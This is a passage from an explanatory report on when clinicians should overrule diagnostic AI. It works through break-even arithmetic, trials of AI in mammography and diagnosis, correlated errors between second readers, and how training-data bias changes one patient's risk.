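The break-even value of s is therefore c(1 − a)/a. In the example, this is 0.6 × 0.05 / 0.95, or about 3.2%. The table shows how the break-even value changes with the AI's accuracy if the clinician always corrects 60% of its errors.

| AI's accuracy | Errors fixed per 1,000 outputs | Break-even share of right outputs overturned |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 120 | 15% |
| 90% | 60 | 6.7% |
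| 95% | 30 | 3.2% |
| 99% | 6 | 0.6% |

The more accurate an AI is, the less often clinicians should overrule it. If an AI is 95% accurate, a clinician who corrected all its errors would still do net harm by overturning more than 5.3% of its correct outputs. If an AI is right 83% of the time, as MAI-DxO was on Microsoft's hardest simulated cases, physicians could overturn about 12% of its correct outputs before doing net harm, but only if they also corrected 60% of its errors.

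Rejecting a wrong output counts as a correction here only if the clinician then reaches the right answer. If an AI wrongly calls a lesion benign, there is only one other answer, so a clinician who rejects the output will be right. But a physician who rejects a wrong diagnosis of lupus may replace it with another wrong diagnosis, which leaves the number of correct decisions unchanged.

The formula also treats all mistakes as equally serious. Correcting a missed clot could save a life, while wrongly overturning a negative output might lead only to an unnecessary scan. If each correction did four times as much good as each wrongly overturned output did harm, the break-even rate for a 95% accurate AI would rise from 3.2% to 12.6%. A clinician who overturned 5% of its right outputs would then do more good than harm.

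### Clinicians with an AI against the AI alone

Many experiments compare clinicians who have an AI with clinicians who don't, which shows whether the AI helps. To find out whether clinicians' checks improve on the AI's outputs, we need to compare clinicians who have the AI with the AI alone. Two studies allow this, and in both, most of the clinicians would have done better by accepting every output.

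Küper and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists to judge whether skin lesions in 24 photographs were benign or malignant. After each answer, they saw simulated AI advice, which was right for 19 of the 24 lesions, and could change their answer.

Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, tested PULSE, a system that combines a language model with medical literature searches. Five junior specialists diagnosed 82 difficult case reports about hormonal and related disorders, then revised each diagnosis after seeing PULSE's output.

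| | Skin lesions (Küper and colleagues) | Hormonal disorders (Huang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 79% | 57% |
| Final accuracy of clinicians with the AI | 65% | 48% to 56% |
| Wrong outputs that clinicians corrected | 44% | 0% to 9% |
| Right outputs that clinicians didn't follow | 30% | 9% to 21% |
| Highest break-even rate | 12% | 6% |

The dermatologists corrected a respectable share of the AI's wrong outputs, but they failed to follow right ones at more than twice the rate that those corrections could offset. They abandoned a correct answer that the AI supported only six times in 5,352 judgements. Nearly all the losses came from the 1,245 times they kept a wrong answer after seeing correct advice. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer only 10% of the time.

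The gap between the dermatologists and the AI is probably exaggerated. Küper and colleagues counted unsure answers, those near the middle of the scale, as wrong, while the simulated advice always clearly favored one answer. The dermatologists also had only a photograph, without the patient's history or a chance to examine the skin. However, the AI's errors were assigned at random, so some of them should have been easy to spot.

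PULSE helped the junior specialists in the other study. Junior specialists working without it averaged 35%, well below what these five achieved with it. Huang and colleagues report that the five corrected between 35% and 47% of their own initial errors after seeing its output. These figures can't go into the break-even formula because they measure how often the doctors corrected their own errors, not PULSE's. Each doctor corrected at most three of PULSE's 35 wrong diagnoses and failed to follow between four and ten of its 47 right ones.

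Six other doctors could see PULSE's output while working on each case, and their results varied more. They were right in 3 to 14 cases that PULSE got wrong, and wrong in 6 to 20 that it got right. The best, a doctor still in training, reached 62%, slightly better than PULSE alone. This suggests that some clinicians can improve on an AI that is usually better than they are, but with so few cases and different doctors in each group, it isn't good evidence that seeing the output first is better.

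Whether overruling an AI helps also depends on the reader and the task. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a 2025 study from Singapore, counted how often the AI and the reader were each right when they disagreed about a mammogram. The AI was right in 67% of its disagreements with junior residents, 63% with senior residents and 55% with consultants. Readers at every level would therefore have been wrong more often than right if they had always kept their own answer in these cases, although only slightly more often for consultants.

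*External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (2025) reported a very different result for an AI tested on children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a rare condition that makes bones break easily. At least five radiologists contradicted the AI in 86 instances, and they were right in 76. Agreement among five radiologists is stronger evidence than one radiologist's opinion, so a single radiologist may not be justified in overruling the AI as readily. Still, the result shows that clinicians can have good reason to overrule an AI more often for some groups of patients than for others.

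To learn whether its clinicians' checks were worthwhile, a hospital would have to find out how often they were right to reject the AI's output. Carey (2026), in *ECR*, describes a pilot project that would let radiologists record their rejection of an AI finding in the system they use to view images. When radiologists discussed it at a congress, one speaker stressed that somebody then has to check what they reject. Some attendees worried that a recorded disagreement could be used against a radiologist, which might discourage people from recording any.

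### What checking costs

Even accurate checks may not be worth the time they take. In all three departments at Urbanside, radiologists spent extra time on the AI's outputs, including in simple cases. They normally asked a colleague for an opinion only when particularly unsure, but the AI gave one on every case. Lebovitz and colleagues warn that managers who buy AI to save time may pressure radiologists to work faster, which would make them less likely to interrogate its outputs.

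At the hospital system with the embolism AI, the average time between a doctor ordering a scan and a radiologist making a diagnosis barely changed after the AI was introduced, rising from 3.6 to 3.7 hours. For scans on which the radiologist found a clot, it rose by about 23 minutes. Radiologists may have spent longer examining the AI's positive outputs, but the measure also includes the time patients and scans spent waiting. Radiologists finished their reports sooner on average when they hovered over an alert than when they didn't, though the typical difference was only a minute or two.

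If each check took two minutes, checking 1,000 outputs would take about 33 hours. The clinician who fixed 30 errors and made 19 correct outputs wrong would gain 11 correct decisions, each taking about three hours of checking. That might be a good use of time if the errors were missed clots, but a poor one if they were small mistakes about bone age. For the breast radiologists, two more minutes would have made each case at least two-thirds longer.

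Further tests cost money and can harm patients. In the trial that Mahdavi and colleagues analysed, an AI and the clinicians reached opposite conclusions about coronary artery disease in 113 of the 625 patients for whom both gave a clear result. If cardiologists ordered more tests after every disagreement, as many said they would, about 18% of these patients would be tested further.

### Choosing which outputs to check

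Checking only some of the AI's outputs may help even when checking all of them does harm. Suppose the 95% accurate AI's errors are concentrated in 200 hard cases, and the clinician again corrects 60% of the wrong outputs and overturns 5% of the right ones.

| Cases | Right outputs | Wrong outputs | Errors fixed | Right outputs spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 easy cases | 790 | 10 | 6 | about 40 | −34 |
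| 200 hard cases | 160 | 40 | 24 | 8 | +16 |
| All 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 30 | about 48 | −18 |

Checking only the hard cases would gain the clinician 16 correct decisions instead of losing 18, and would take about 7 hours instead of 33. The clinician would probably be less accurate on hard cases than on easy ones. But with 40 errors among 200 outputs, the clinician could overturn up to 15% of the correct ones before the checks introduced more errors than they corrected.

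It is difficult to know which cases are hard before anyone has the ground truth. The confidence scores and alerts for unusual data that Cabitza and Parimbelli propose could help, if a hospital has confirmed that these signals pick out the AI's errors. Clinicians can also read each case first and look again only when the AI disagrees. But this saves little time because they still read every case, and it misses errors that both the clinician and the AI make, as happened with some nodules in Damar and Yaman's study.

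*AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction* (Sanchez, Alford and colleagues, 2023) proposes using a second model to predict when a radiologist will disagree with the first. The design is based on records from a Vietnamese hospital where radiologists used an AI that looks for a range of findings on chest X-rays. The AI's output for a given finding differed from the radiologist's final report in 6.5% of cases on average.

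Under the proposal, the radiologist has to answer yes or no about any serious finding on which the second model predicts disagreement, whether or not the AI detected it. Less serious findings with predicted disagreement appear in a list the radiologist can look through. If the AI detects something and the second model predicts agreement, the finding goes into the report automatically, though the radiologist can remove it. If a further model rates an output about a serious finding as trustworthy but the radiologist rejects that output, the system requests an opinion from another reader.

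Sanchez and colleagues simulated how the model that predicts disagreement would affect radiologists' workload, but they didn't build it. They assumed that the model would catch 80% of disagreements and that 5% of actual disagreements about serious findings would go to another reader. The workload fell by about 5% if the model raised a false alarm in 3% of the cases where the radiologist and AI agreed, but rose by 12% if it did so in 10% of them.

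False alarms matter so much because disagreement is rare. At a disagreement rate of 6.5%, 1,000 outputs would include 65 disagreements, and the model would correctly predict 52 of them. A false-alarm rate of 3% would add about 28 unnecessary warnings, but a rate of 10% would add about 94, so most of the warnings would be false. The workload figures are rough because Sanchez and colleagues estimated the effort for each step instead of timing radiologists.

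The simulation didn't test whether the system would make reports more accurate. The model predicts when the radiologist will disagree with the AI, which may not be when the AI is wrong. One radiologist had labelled more than 99% of the X-rays, so a model trained on these records would mostly learn that person's habits. If the radiologist tended to accept a certain kind of wrong output, the model would predict agreement, and the error would go into the report unchecked. Training the model on confirmed diagnoses would avoid this problem, but the hospital would first have to obtain them, including for patients on whom the radiologist and the AI had agreed.

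## Whether a colleague's opinion adds independent evidence

Sanchez and colleagues proposed a system that would send some disputed findings to another reader. Many clinicians already ask a colleague when an AI's output puzzles them. A second opinion helps if the colleague notices something the first clinician missed. But two clinicians who trained in the same department, look at the same image and have seen the same AI output may well make the same mistake.

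### What different people can add

Bob might get an informal second opinion by showing the X-ray to another lung specialist on her rounds. She may see something he overlooked, but the way he asks may reveal what he already thinks. In a formal second reading, another clinician routinely reads every image, which can catch errors that the first clinician never suspected and so would not have asked about.

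A case conference gives several clinicians more of the patient's record to review together. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes GEMINI, a Scottish study in which small groups of readers reviewed mammograms that an AI had flagged. The readers dismissed most of the flags. In 54% of the dismissals, their reason was that the woman's earlier mammograms showed no notable change.

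A data engineer may know that last week's software update changed how the system crops images, and a patient may know that the shadow on her scan is where she once had surgery. Neither reads X-rays as well as Bob, but they are unlikely to repeat his mistake because they know things he can't see in the image. A second radiologist reads X-rays better than they do but usually works from the same image as Bob, and so is more likely to make the same mistake.

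### The arithmetic of shared mistakes

Suppose an AI gives 100 wrong outputs, and each of two clinicians fails to notice 30 of them. If their errors are independent, they both miss 30% of 30%, or 9 outputs. If their errors are correlated, they both miss more. With p as each clinician's miss rate and ρ as the correlation, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones:

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

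If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the probability that both clinicians miss a wrong output is 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.195. Of every 100 wrong outputs, the first clinician misses 30, and the second catches 21 of those if their errors are independent but only 10 or 11 if the correlation is 0.5.

Errors can be correlated even if the clinicians never speak to each other. Suppose 30 of the 100 wrong outputs are subtle, and each clinician misses 24 of these and 6 of the other 70, which is still 30 in total. Even if they work separately and chance alone decides which outputs each of them misses within the two groups, they will miss about 20 of the same ones. *Consensus-Level and Cluster-Adjusted Evaluation of a Large Language Model for Diagnostic Extraction*, a study of diagnoses based on radiology reports, found that variation in the diagnoses came mostly from the cases, not the readers.

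A second clinician can also reject correct outputs. If each clinician independently rejects 5% of them, nearly 10% will be rejected by at least one of the two. A department therefore needs a way to settle disagreements, or a second clinician could easily push the department past the break-even rate.

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) provides data from which we can estimate the correlation between two readers' errors. A radiologist or an AI read each mammogram first, and a second reader, always a radiologist, then reviewed it with the first reader's marks visible. The first reader missed a cancer in 52 readings, and the second reader also missed it in 32 of them. If their errors had been independent, we would expect about 6 shared misses. We estimate a correlation of about 0.6, though this combines the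 effect of difficult cancers with the effect of seeing the first reader's marks.

### What makes clinicians err together

A wrong output biases two clinicians toward the same error when both see it before forming their own opinions. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-rays, found that wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most easily misled in Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment. Two junior doctors who have seen the same wrong output are therefore unlikely to be much of a check on each other.

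Seniority can have a similar effect. If a consultant accepts the output aloud, a junior colleague who doubts it must contradict both the consultant and the AI. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support for medical emergencies, clinicians worried that departing from the AI's recommendation could make their team distrust them or have legal consequences. One thought that departing from it would be harder for junior physicians. *The AI Colleague* recommends extending existing team training to AI outputs. Under that training's "two-challenge rule", anyone with a safety concern has to raise it at least twice, then take it further if the team doesn't acknowledge it.

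Shared training probably also makes colleagues' opinions less independent, because people who learned from the same teachers and cases may overlook the same things. A hospital could get a more independent opinion by asking someone from another department, but that person may know less about the task.

The simplest way to reduce the correlation is for clinicians to record their opinions before seeing the AI's output or hearing their colleagues' views. If they then discuss the case, the most junior person can speak first. GEMINI followed part of this procedure by hiding the AI's output until the human readers had reached a final decision. The AI then flagged 1,345 of the 10,889 women whom the readers hadn't recalled for further tests. After another review, the readers recalled 55 of them and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 found by routine screening.

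Four of those 11 women had already been through arbitration, in which a group of readers discusses the mammograms and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. The group had decided against recalling these four, but readers looked at their mammograms again because an AI that had played no part in the discussion flagged them. The reviews took at most about 18 hours in total, with two or three readers in each. De Vries and colleagues don't yet have the three years of follow-up needed to know how many of the dismissed flags were also right.

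Some evidence favours showing clinicians the AI's output earlier. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 studies by Liu and colleagues, in which clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when the clinician and the AI worked one after the other. This doesn't necessarily conflict with GEMINI, because seeing a good AI's output early may make a clinician more accurate, but it also makes their opinion less useful as a check on the AI.

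Revealing where an opinion came from may also help. Sossavi and colleagues' second readers corrected a first reader's error in 19.1% of cases when they knew whether the first reader was a person or the AI, and in 13.6% when they didn't. They were also about twice as likely to overturn a wrong AI reading as a wrong human one. Sossavi and colleagues interpret this as greater scrutiny of the AI, but the AI's errors may have been easier to spot. Many were false alarms about harmless calcium deposits, and the second readers corrected 63% of its false alarms about the larger deposits but 21% of those about benign masses.

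### Replacing or directing the second reader

Breast screening provides the best evidence on second readings because many programmes already have two people read every mammogram. The largest randomized trial of AI in such readings, MASAI, assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. The AI assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, the AI sent about 90% of mammograms to a single radiologist.

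*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that MASAI's radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, while their reading workload fell by 44%. The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, those discovered between a clear screening result and the next screening, because a programme can find more cancers and still miss dangerous ones. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* in January 2026. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its target of ruling out an increase of 20% or more.

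Other studies gave the AI a more independent role. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial reviewed in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, the AI replaced one of two radiologists. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists in that trial couldn't see the AI's results when they read the mammograms. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) also replaced the second reader with AI. They used stored mammograms from two London screening centres and had pairs of readers arbitrate.

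| Study | AI's role | Could the human readers see its output? | Result, compared with two human readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Chose which mammograms got a second reading and marked suspicious areas | Yes | Sensitivity 80.5% instead of 73.8%; specificity 98.5% in both groups |
| ScreenTrustCAD | Replaced one reader | Not in their own readings | 4% more cancers found (95% interval 0% to 9%) |
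| GEMINI | Flagged women after the human decision | Only in the extra review | 11 more cancers found, in addition to 106 |
| Warren and colleagues | Replaced the second reader | Only in arbitration | Sensitivity 49.2% instead of 48.0% |

The sensitivities in the first and last rows aren't comparable. Warren and colleagues counted cancers diagnosed up to 39 months after screening, many of which nobody would have been expected to find earlier.

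MASAI is strong evidence that most mammograms don't need a second radiologist if an AI helps choose the ones that do. But it doesn't show whether its radiologists would have caught more of the AI's errors by reading the mammograms before seeing the AI's output. All the radiologists in the AI group had the same kind of support, so the trial compares two whole ways of working. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that a trial begun in November will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years.

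Warren and colleagues' results show how easily arbitration can discard independent evidence. Before arbitration, at least one reader in the AI workflow had flagged 32.4% of the interval cancers, compared with 15.4% for two human readers. After arbitration, the figures were 8.8% and 5.9%. The pairs of readers had overruled the AI in 93 cases where it correctly recalled a woman who had cancer or later developed it. Some of the gap before arbitration comes from the definition of interval cancers, which are those that the original human readers and their arbitration missed.

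Experts had marked the cancer's location in 84 of these cases, and in 36 of those the AI had marked somewhere else. A reader who saw a box in the wrong place had good reason to reject it, even though the woman had cancer or would develop it. Arbitration in the AI workflow also removed about 3,900 false alarms, or roughly 33 for each correct recall it overturned. The AI supplied evidence that the first reader lacked, but the people arbitrating couldn't always tell which of its flags were right.

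Replacing the second reader with AI halved the number of ordinary readings but increased the number of arbitrations by 53%. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would still fall by 40% if an arbitration took five times as long as an ordinary reading.

### Pooling opinions and discussing them

A group can also combine its members' opinions without discussing them. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, did this with 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses that physicians had submitted for 2,133 written cases, and with lists from five language models. A diagnosis scored 1 point for first place on a list, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, and lists from more accurate sources were given more weight.

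Suppose a physician lists pneumonia first and heart failure second, while a model lists heart failure first and a lung clot second. If both lists count equally, with 1 point for first place and 0.5 for second, heart failure wins with 1.5 points, ahead of pneumonia with 1 and the clot with 0.5. The lists can be combined this way without changing either one.

Groups that combined physicians and models did better than groups of only physicians or only models. Physicians left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 49% of cases overall, and in 62% to 70% of the cases where a model had left it off, depending on the model. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.3, so the physicians' and models' errors overlapped but were far from identical. The correlation is lower than in Sossavi and colleagues' study, perhaps partly because nobody here had seen anyone else's answer, but the tasks were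 too different for a direct comparison.

The gain in practice may be smaller. The platform's editors chose cases partly for their educational value, and newer models have overtaken all five tested. Adding a physician helped the best model least, so it might help a current model even less.

People don't always combine opinions this well themselves. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, asked members of the public to decide whether film reviews were positive or negative, with advice from an AI. Participants who also saw a second opinion on every review followed the AI's wrong advice less often but rejected more of its correct advice, and their overall accuracy didn't change significantly. One likely reason is that the second opinion often disagreed with the AI when the AI was right.

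In a third experiment, participants could ask for a second opinion when they wanted one. Those who asked at least once followed wrong advice less often without rejecting correct advice more often, but only when the second opinions agreed with the AI fairly often. This somewhat supports Bob's habit of asking colleagues about doubtful cases rather than all of them. However, the result may not hold for doctors reading X-rays, and people who choose to ask may differ from those who don't. Zöller and colleagues suggest a similar rule for doctors, in which another physician gives an opinion only if the first is unsure or disagrees with the models.

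There is less evidence on groups that discuss an AI's advice face to face. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in which child-protection teams used an algorithm to help make decisions. The paper suggests that working in teams may have contributed to the tool's success, and cites earlier studies in which groups with AI support made better or fairer decisions than individuals. But the experiment couldn't compare teams with people working alone. How well a group decides may depend on whether its members pool what they know or settle on the first confident opinion.

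### Useful testimony and mere endorsement

Colleagues can also tell a clinician how an AI has performed for them, but what they say may not justify trusting it. Ferrario and Loi's naive enthusiast, for example, may trust an AI on the "superficial testimony of peers". If five colleagues tell Bob that the tool is great because it is easy to use, they have given him no evidence about whether its labels are right. If four of them are repeating what the first one said, he has only one independent opinion.

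*Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) suggests letting team members upvote an AI's recommendation to show others what the team thinks of it. An upvote from someone who had independently examined the case could be useful. But the vote count alone doesn't distinguish these upvotes from those of people who glanced at the output or followed earlier votes.

*Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024) describes a more informative kind of record, called social transparency, which is attached to an AI's output and shows who did what with it, when and why. In a hospital, an entry might record that Dr A rejected a nodule flag on 3 March because the AI had mistaken an old rib fracture for a nodule, and that a CT scan a week later showed no nodule. Without access to the model's workings, Bob can look for a rib fracture on his own patient's X-ray and see that the CT scan supported Dr A.

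The outcome is an important part of the entry because without it, the record shows only that Dr A disagreed with the AI, and both Dr A and later readers may have been wrong to dismiss such flags. Even with outcomes, the record may mislead if people add the failures they remember and leave out the hundreds of correct flags. Bob can't work out the error rate from ten entries about false alarms on rib fractures unless he also knows how many rib fracture flags there were in total. And if everyone reads the entries before looking at the X-ray, they may all learn to ignore the same kind of flag, even when it marks a cancer. It would be safer for Bob to form his own opinion before consulting the record.

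### A second AI as the colleague

Clinicians can consult a second AI quickly and without interrupting a colleague. In Zöller and colleagues' study, adding either of the two best models to a group of physicians improved the group's diagnoses more than adding another physician did. In one of Lu and colleagues' experiments, second opinions had much the same effect whether participants thought the opinions came from people or from another AI.

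But those findings don't show whether one AI is a good check on another. Zöller and colleagues found that language models agreed with each other more than with physicians, especially when both were wrong. A physician who asks a second model about the first model's diagnosis may therefore get the same mistake again. The risk is probably greatest when both answers come from the same model, as in MAI-DxO, where one model plays all five "doctors". Assigning one of them to look for contrary evidence may still help, but they may all lack the same knowledge.

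Clinicians' errors aren't fully independent of AI errors either. *The PERFORM Study* compared language models with trainee doctors on obstetrics and gynaecology questions and found a correlation of 0.67 between the two groups' error patterns. This figure describes groups of people and models, so it can't go directly into the formula for two clinicians, but it suggests that many of the same questions were hard for both.

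Adding AIs beyond the first few may bring little benefit. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested how people used advice from one, three or five AIs on three non-medical prediction tasks. In two of the tasks, people made more accurate decisions with three AIs than with one, but five brought no further improvement. In most conditions, people became more confident after seeing the advice, and the number of AIs seemed to make little difference. A clinician could likewise feel reassured by several models that agree only because they learned from similar data.

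A second model could be more useful for revealing that a recommendation is fragile than for confirming it. If a hospital ran several models with different designs and training data, and they disagreed as Barreñada and colleagues' ovarian tumour models did, the clinician would know that the recommendation depended on how the developers had built the model. Agreement would be less informative, because all the models would have received the same patient data. If the X-ray belonged to someone else, they could all label it correctly and still be wrong about the patient.

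## What a review of training-data bias can say about one patient

Several models can be wrong about the same patient because they all learned from data that left out or misdescribed people like that patient. A clinician who suspects this can review the training data for sources of bias, meaning a model's systematic tendency to make more errors, or more harmful ones, in some groups than in others. The review can show that patients with a negative output are still at higher risk in one group than in another, but it can't show that the output for a particular patient is wrong.

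### How bias gets into a model

The best-known cause of training-data bias is that some groups are rare in the data. Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues (2026) report in *From Algorithm to Bedside* that skin-lesion models trained mostly on light skin do worse on darker skin. The dermatologists who label the training images also do worse on darker skin. Adding more images of dark skin might therefore fix only part of the problem if the same dermatologists label them.

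Labels can also reflect unequal care. In a region where poorer patients with chest pain get fewer CT scans, some of their blood clots are missed, and those patients are recorded as healthy. A model trained on these records may treat the same signs as less dangerous in poorer patients. More records of the same kind wouldn't help, because their labels would have the same kind of errors.

Developers sometimes use a proxy, such as past spending, in place of a target that is hard to measure, such as illness. The model can then predict the proxy accurately for everyone and still mislead a clinician who wants to know how ill a patient is.

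A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease. The Mount Sinai model that recognized the intensive care unit's X-ray machine had learned one. Shortcuts can harm a particular group, for example if its members mostly attend a clinic with a different machine. Their X-rays lack the mark that the model associates with serious illness, so the model may miss those who are ill.

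People can't see every feature that a model could use in this way. *Possible Bias in Supervised Deep Learning Algorithms for CT Lung Nodule Detection*, a 2022 review, describes work by Banerjee and colleagues in which AI models predicted patients' self-reported race from medical images alone, including chest CT scans. Age and tissue density didn't account for the result, and the models could still predict race when the images were so degraded that experts couldn't recognize them as medical. A diagnostic model could therefore use race, although this work doesn't show that any particular one does. Clinicians can't rule it out by looking at the image, nor can developers by leaving race out of the inputs.

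Some instruments are also less accurate for some patients. Pulse oximeters estimate blood oxygen through the skin, and Abdelqader and colleagues cite a finding that these devices miss low oxygen three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. This error affects a whole group, unlike a mistyped value in one patient's record. A model that uses oximeter readings may be trained on inaccurate values and then receive more of them in use.

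### From a cost score to language models

The standard example of a bad proxy is an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex health needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. The algorithm predicted the cost of care, and health systems had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, largely because Black patients had less access to care. Removing the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

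Obermeyer and colleagues found the disparity by comparing the algorithm's scores with signs of illness. A reviewer could have missed it by only counting the Black patients in the training data, or by comparing the predictions with actual costs, which the algorithm may have predicted quite well. If a Black patient scored just below the cut-off, the finding gives the clinician a good reason to look at the patient's illnesses directly. It doesn't prove that this patient's score is too low, because a patient with good access to care may have had costs that matched their needs.

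Models that read medical images can show similar disparities. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied models that classify chest X-rays, using three large datasets and one that combined several sources. They looked for underdiagnosis, where a model labels an ill person as healthy, which may delay care. The models consistently underdiagnosed patients from under-served groups, including female patients, Black patients and patients of low socioeconomic status. The pattern appeared in several datasets, so a quirk of one hospital is unlikely to explain it.

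Newer kinds of model haven't removed these gaps. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, a 2025 study, examined a model that learns from images and text together. On MIMIC, a large and diverse collection of chest X-rays, the rate of underdiagnosis differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Each group had more than 25,000 cases, so a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

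In the same study, groups with more underdiagnosis tended to have less overdiagnosis, in which the model flags a finding in a healthy person. This could happen if the model gave some groups lower scores overall but used the same threshold for everyone. In those groups, its negative outputs would then deserve less confidence, and its positive outputs might deserve more.

Reviewers often can't examine a language model's training data. EHRYourWay, which sells electronic health record software, offers a tool that suggests diagnoses using a model from OpenAI. The company says the model was trained on "broad medical and general knowledge" and that EHRYourWay doesn't control the training data. A clinician can't learn from this description how many patients of a given kind the training data included, or who diagnosed them.

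A clinic could test a diagnostic tool by giving it the same written case twice and changing only the patient's race. If the suggested diagnosis changed, the clinic would know that the tool responds to race in that case, but not which diagnosis was better. The test is harder to interpret for age or sex, because these often should affect a diagnosis.

Some of the bias may arise before the language model writes anything. Ambient scribes transcribe a consultation and draft the clinical note. Abdelqader and colleagues cite a review that raised open questions about racial and dialect disparities in the speech recognition these scribes use. If the software mistranscribes a patient's words because of their dialect, a symptom may be missing from the note, and any AI that later uses the note will miss it too.

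### Going through a review

Reviewers normally begin by checking which hospitals supplied the patients, what criteria included or excluded them, and how many belonged to each relevant group. A group's size matters more than its share of the data. A group that makes up 2% of a million patients gives the model 20,000 people to learn from, while one that makes up half of a dataset of 100 gives it only 50. The type of care also matters. Abdelqader and colleagues warn that a model developed on patients referred to specialist hospitals may give miscalibrated risks in primary care.

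The reviewer then asks what the model predicts and how people assigned the labels. A developer can define sepsis by billing codes, formal surveillance criteria, doctors' notes or the treatment patients received, and Abdelqader and colleagues point out that each definition leads to a different model. The reviewer also asks whether every group was equally likely to get the test that produced the label.

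Faulty labels can make a biased model look fair. If 20 people in a group have a disease but five of them never had the scan that would have revealed it, the labels include only 15 cases. A model that flags 14 of those 15 and none of the other five has a measured sensitivity of 93% but a true sensitivity of 70%. To find the difference, someone would have to scan members of the group who hadn't qualified for a scan in ordinary care.

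The reviewer should next check performance in each group, preferably on patients from hospitals that didn't supply the training data. They should look for the number of ill patients behind each sensitivity figure and for a confidence interval, which gives the range of values reasonably consistent with the results. Research reviews often use "risk of bias" to mean the risk that a study's results are untrustworthy. Abdelqader and colleagues cite a review that rated almost all of 232 COVID-19 prediction models at high or unclear risk of bias in this sense, which is not a finding that the models treated groups unequally.

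Finally, the reviewer has to decide whether this patient resembles the people in the test, and broad categories make this difficult. A Bangladeshi woman in London and a Chinese man in California may both count as "Asian" in a table of results. The patient may also belong to a group that nobody thought to test separately. An error analysis is better suited to finding such groups.

### What the result means for one patient

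Suppose an AI that detects a disease affecting 10% of patients has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%. A review finds that its sensitivity is 92.5% in group A, which makes up 80% of patients, but only 80% in group B. Specificity and prevalence are the same in both groups. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 patients.

| | Group A | Group B | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
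| Ill patients | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Ill patients the AI misses | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Healthy patients the AI leaves unflagged | 648 | 162 | 810 |
| Risk of disease after a negative output | 0.9% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| Risk of disease after a positive output | 51% | 47% | 50% |

With p as the prevalence, the risk that remains after a negative output is

p(1 − sensitivity) / [p(1 − sensitivity) + (1 − p) × specificity]

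For group B, this is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.81), or about 2.4%. That is more than two and a half times the risk in group A and twice the average a clinician would assume without the review.

Whether the difference matters depends on the risk at which the clinician would act. A clinician who orders a CT scan whenever the risk is above 2% would scan a patient from group B but not one from group A. With a cut-off of 5%, the clinician would scan neither. If CT detected every case, scanning everyone with a negative output would find one missed case per 42 scans in group B and one per 109 in group A.

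The review gives clinicians no reason to reverse the negative outputs in group B, because reversing all 166 would correct four errors and introduce 162. The bias also makes little difference when the AI flags a patient, because the risk after a positive output is about 50% in both groups.

The patient's symptoms can widen the gap in risk between the two groups. If the risk given those symptoms is 40% before the AI gives its output, a negative output would leave a risk of 5% in group A and 13% in group B, assuming that the AI's sensitivity and specificity are the same for patients with those symptoms. The review is therefore most useful when the clinician already has some reason to suspect the disease.

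Equal sensitivity wouldn't guarantee equal risk either. If the AI detected 92.5% of cases in both groups but the disease were twice as common in group B, group B's risk after a negative output would be 2.0%, not far below the 2.4% in the table. If group B had both the lower sensitivity and the higher prevalence, its risk would be 5.3%. A clinician needs to know how common the disease is in each group as well as how often the AI detects it.

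These figures depend on the two sensitivities being exact. If the sensitivities came from a test on these 1,000 patients, the 80% for group B would be based on only 20 ill people. Its 95% confidence interval would be about 58% to 92%, so the risk after a negative output could be from 1% to 5%. The interval for group A would be about 85% to 96%, and the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

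With ten times as many patients and the same results, the interval for group B would narrow to 74% to 85%, which corresponds to a remaining risk of 1.8% to 3.1%. The intervals for groups A and B would then no longer overlap. When a developer reports no significant difference between groups, the reason may be that the test included very few ill people from the smaller group.

### What documentation a clinician can get

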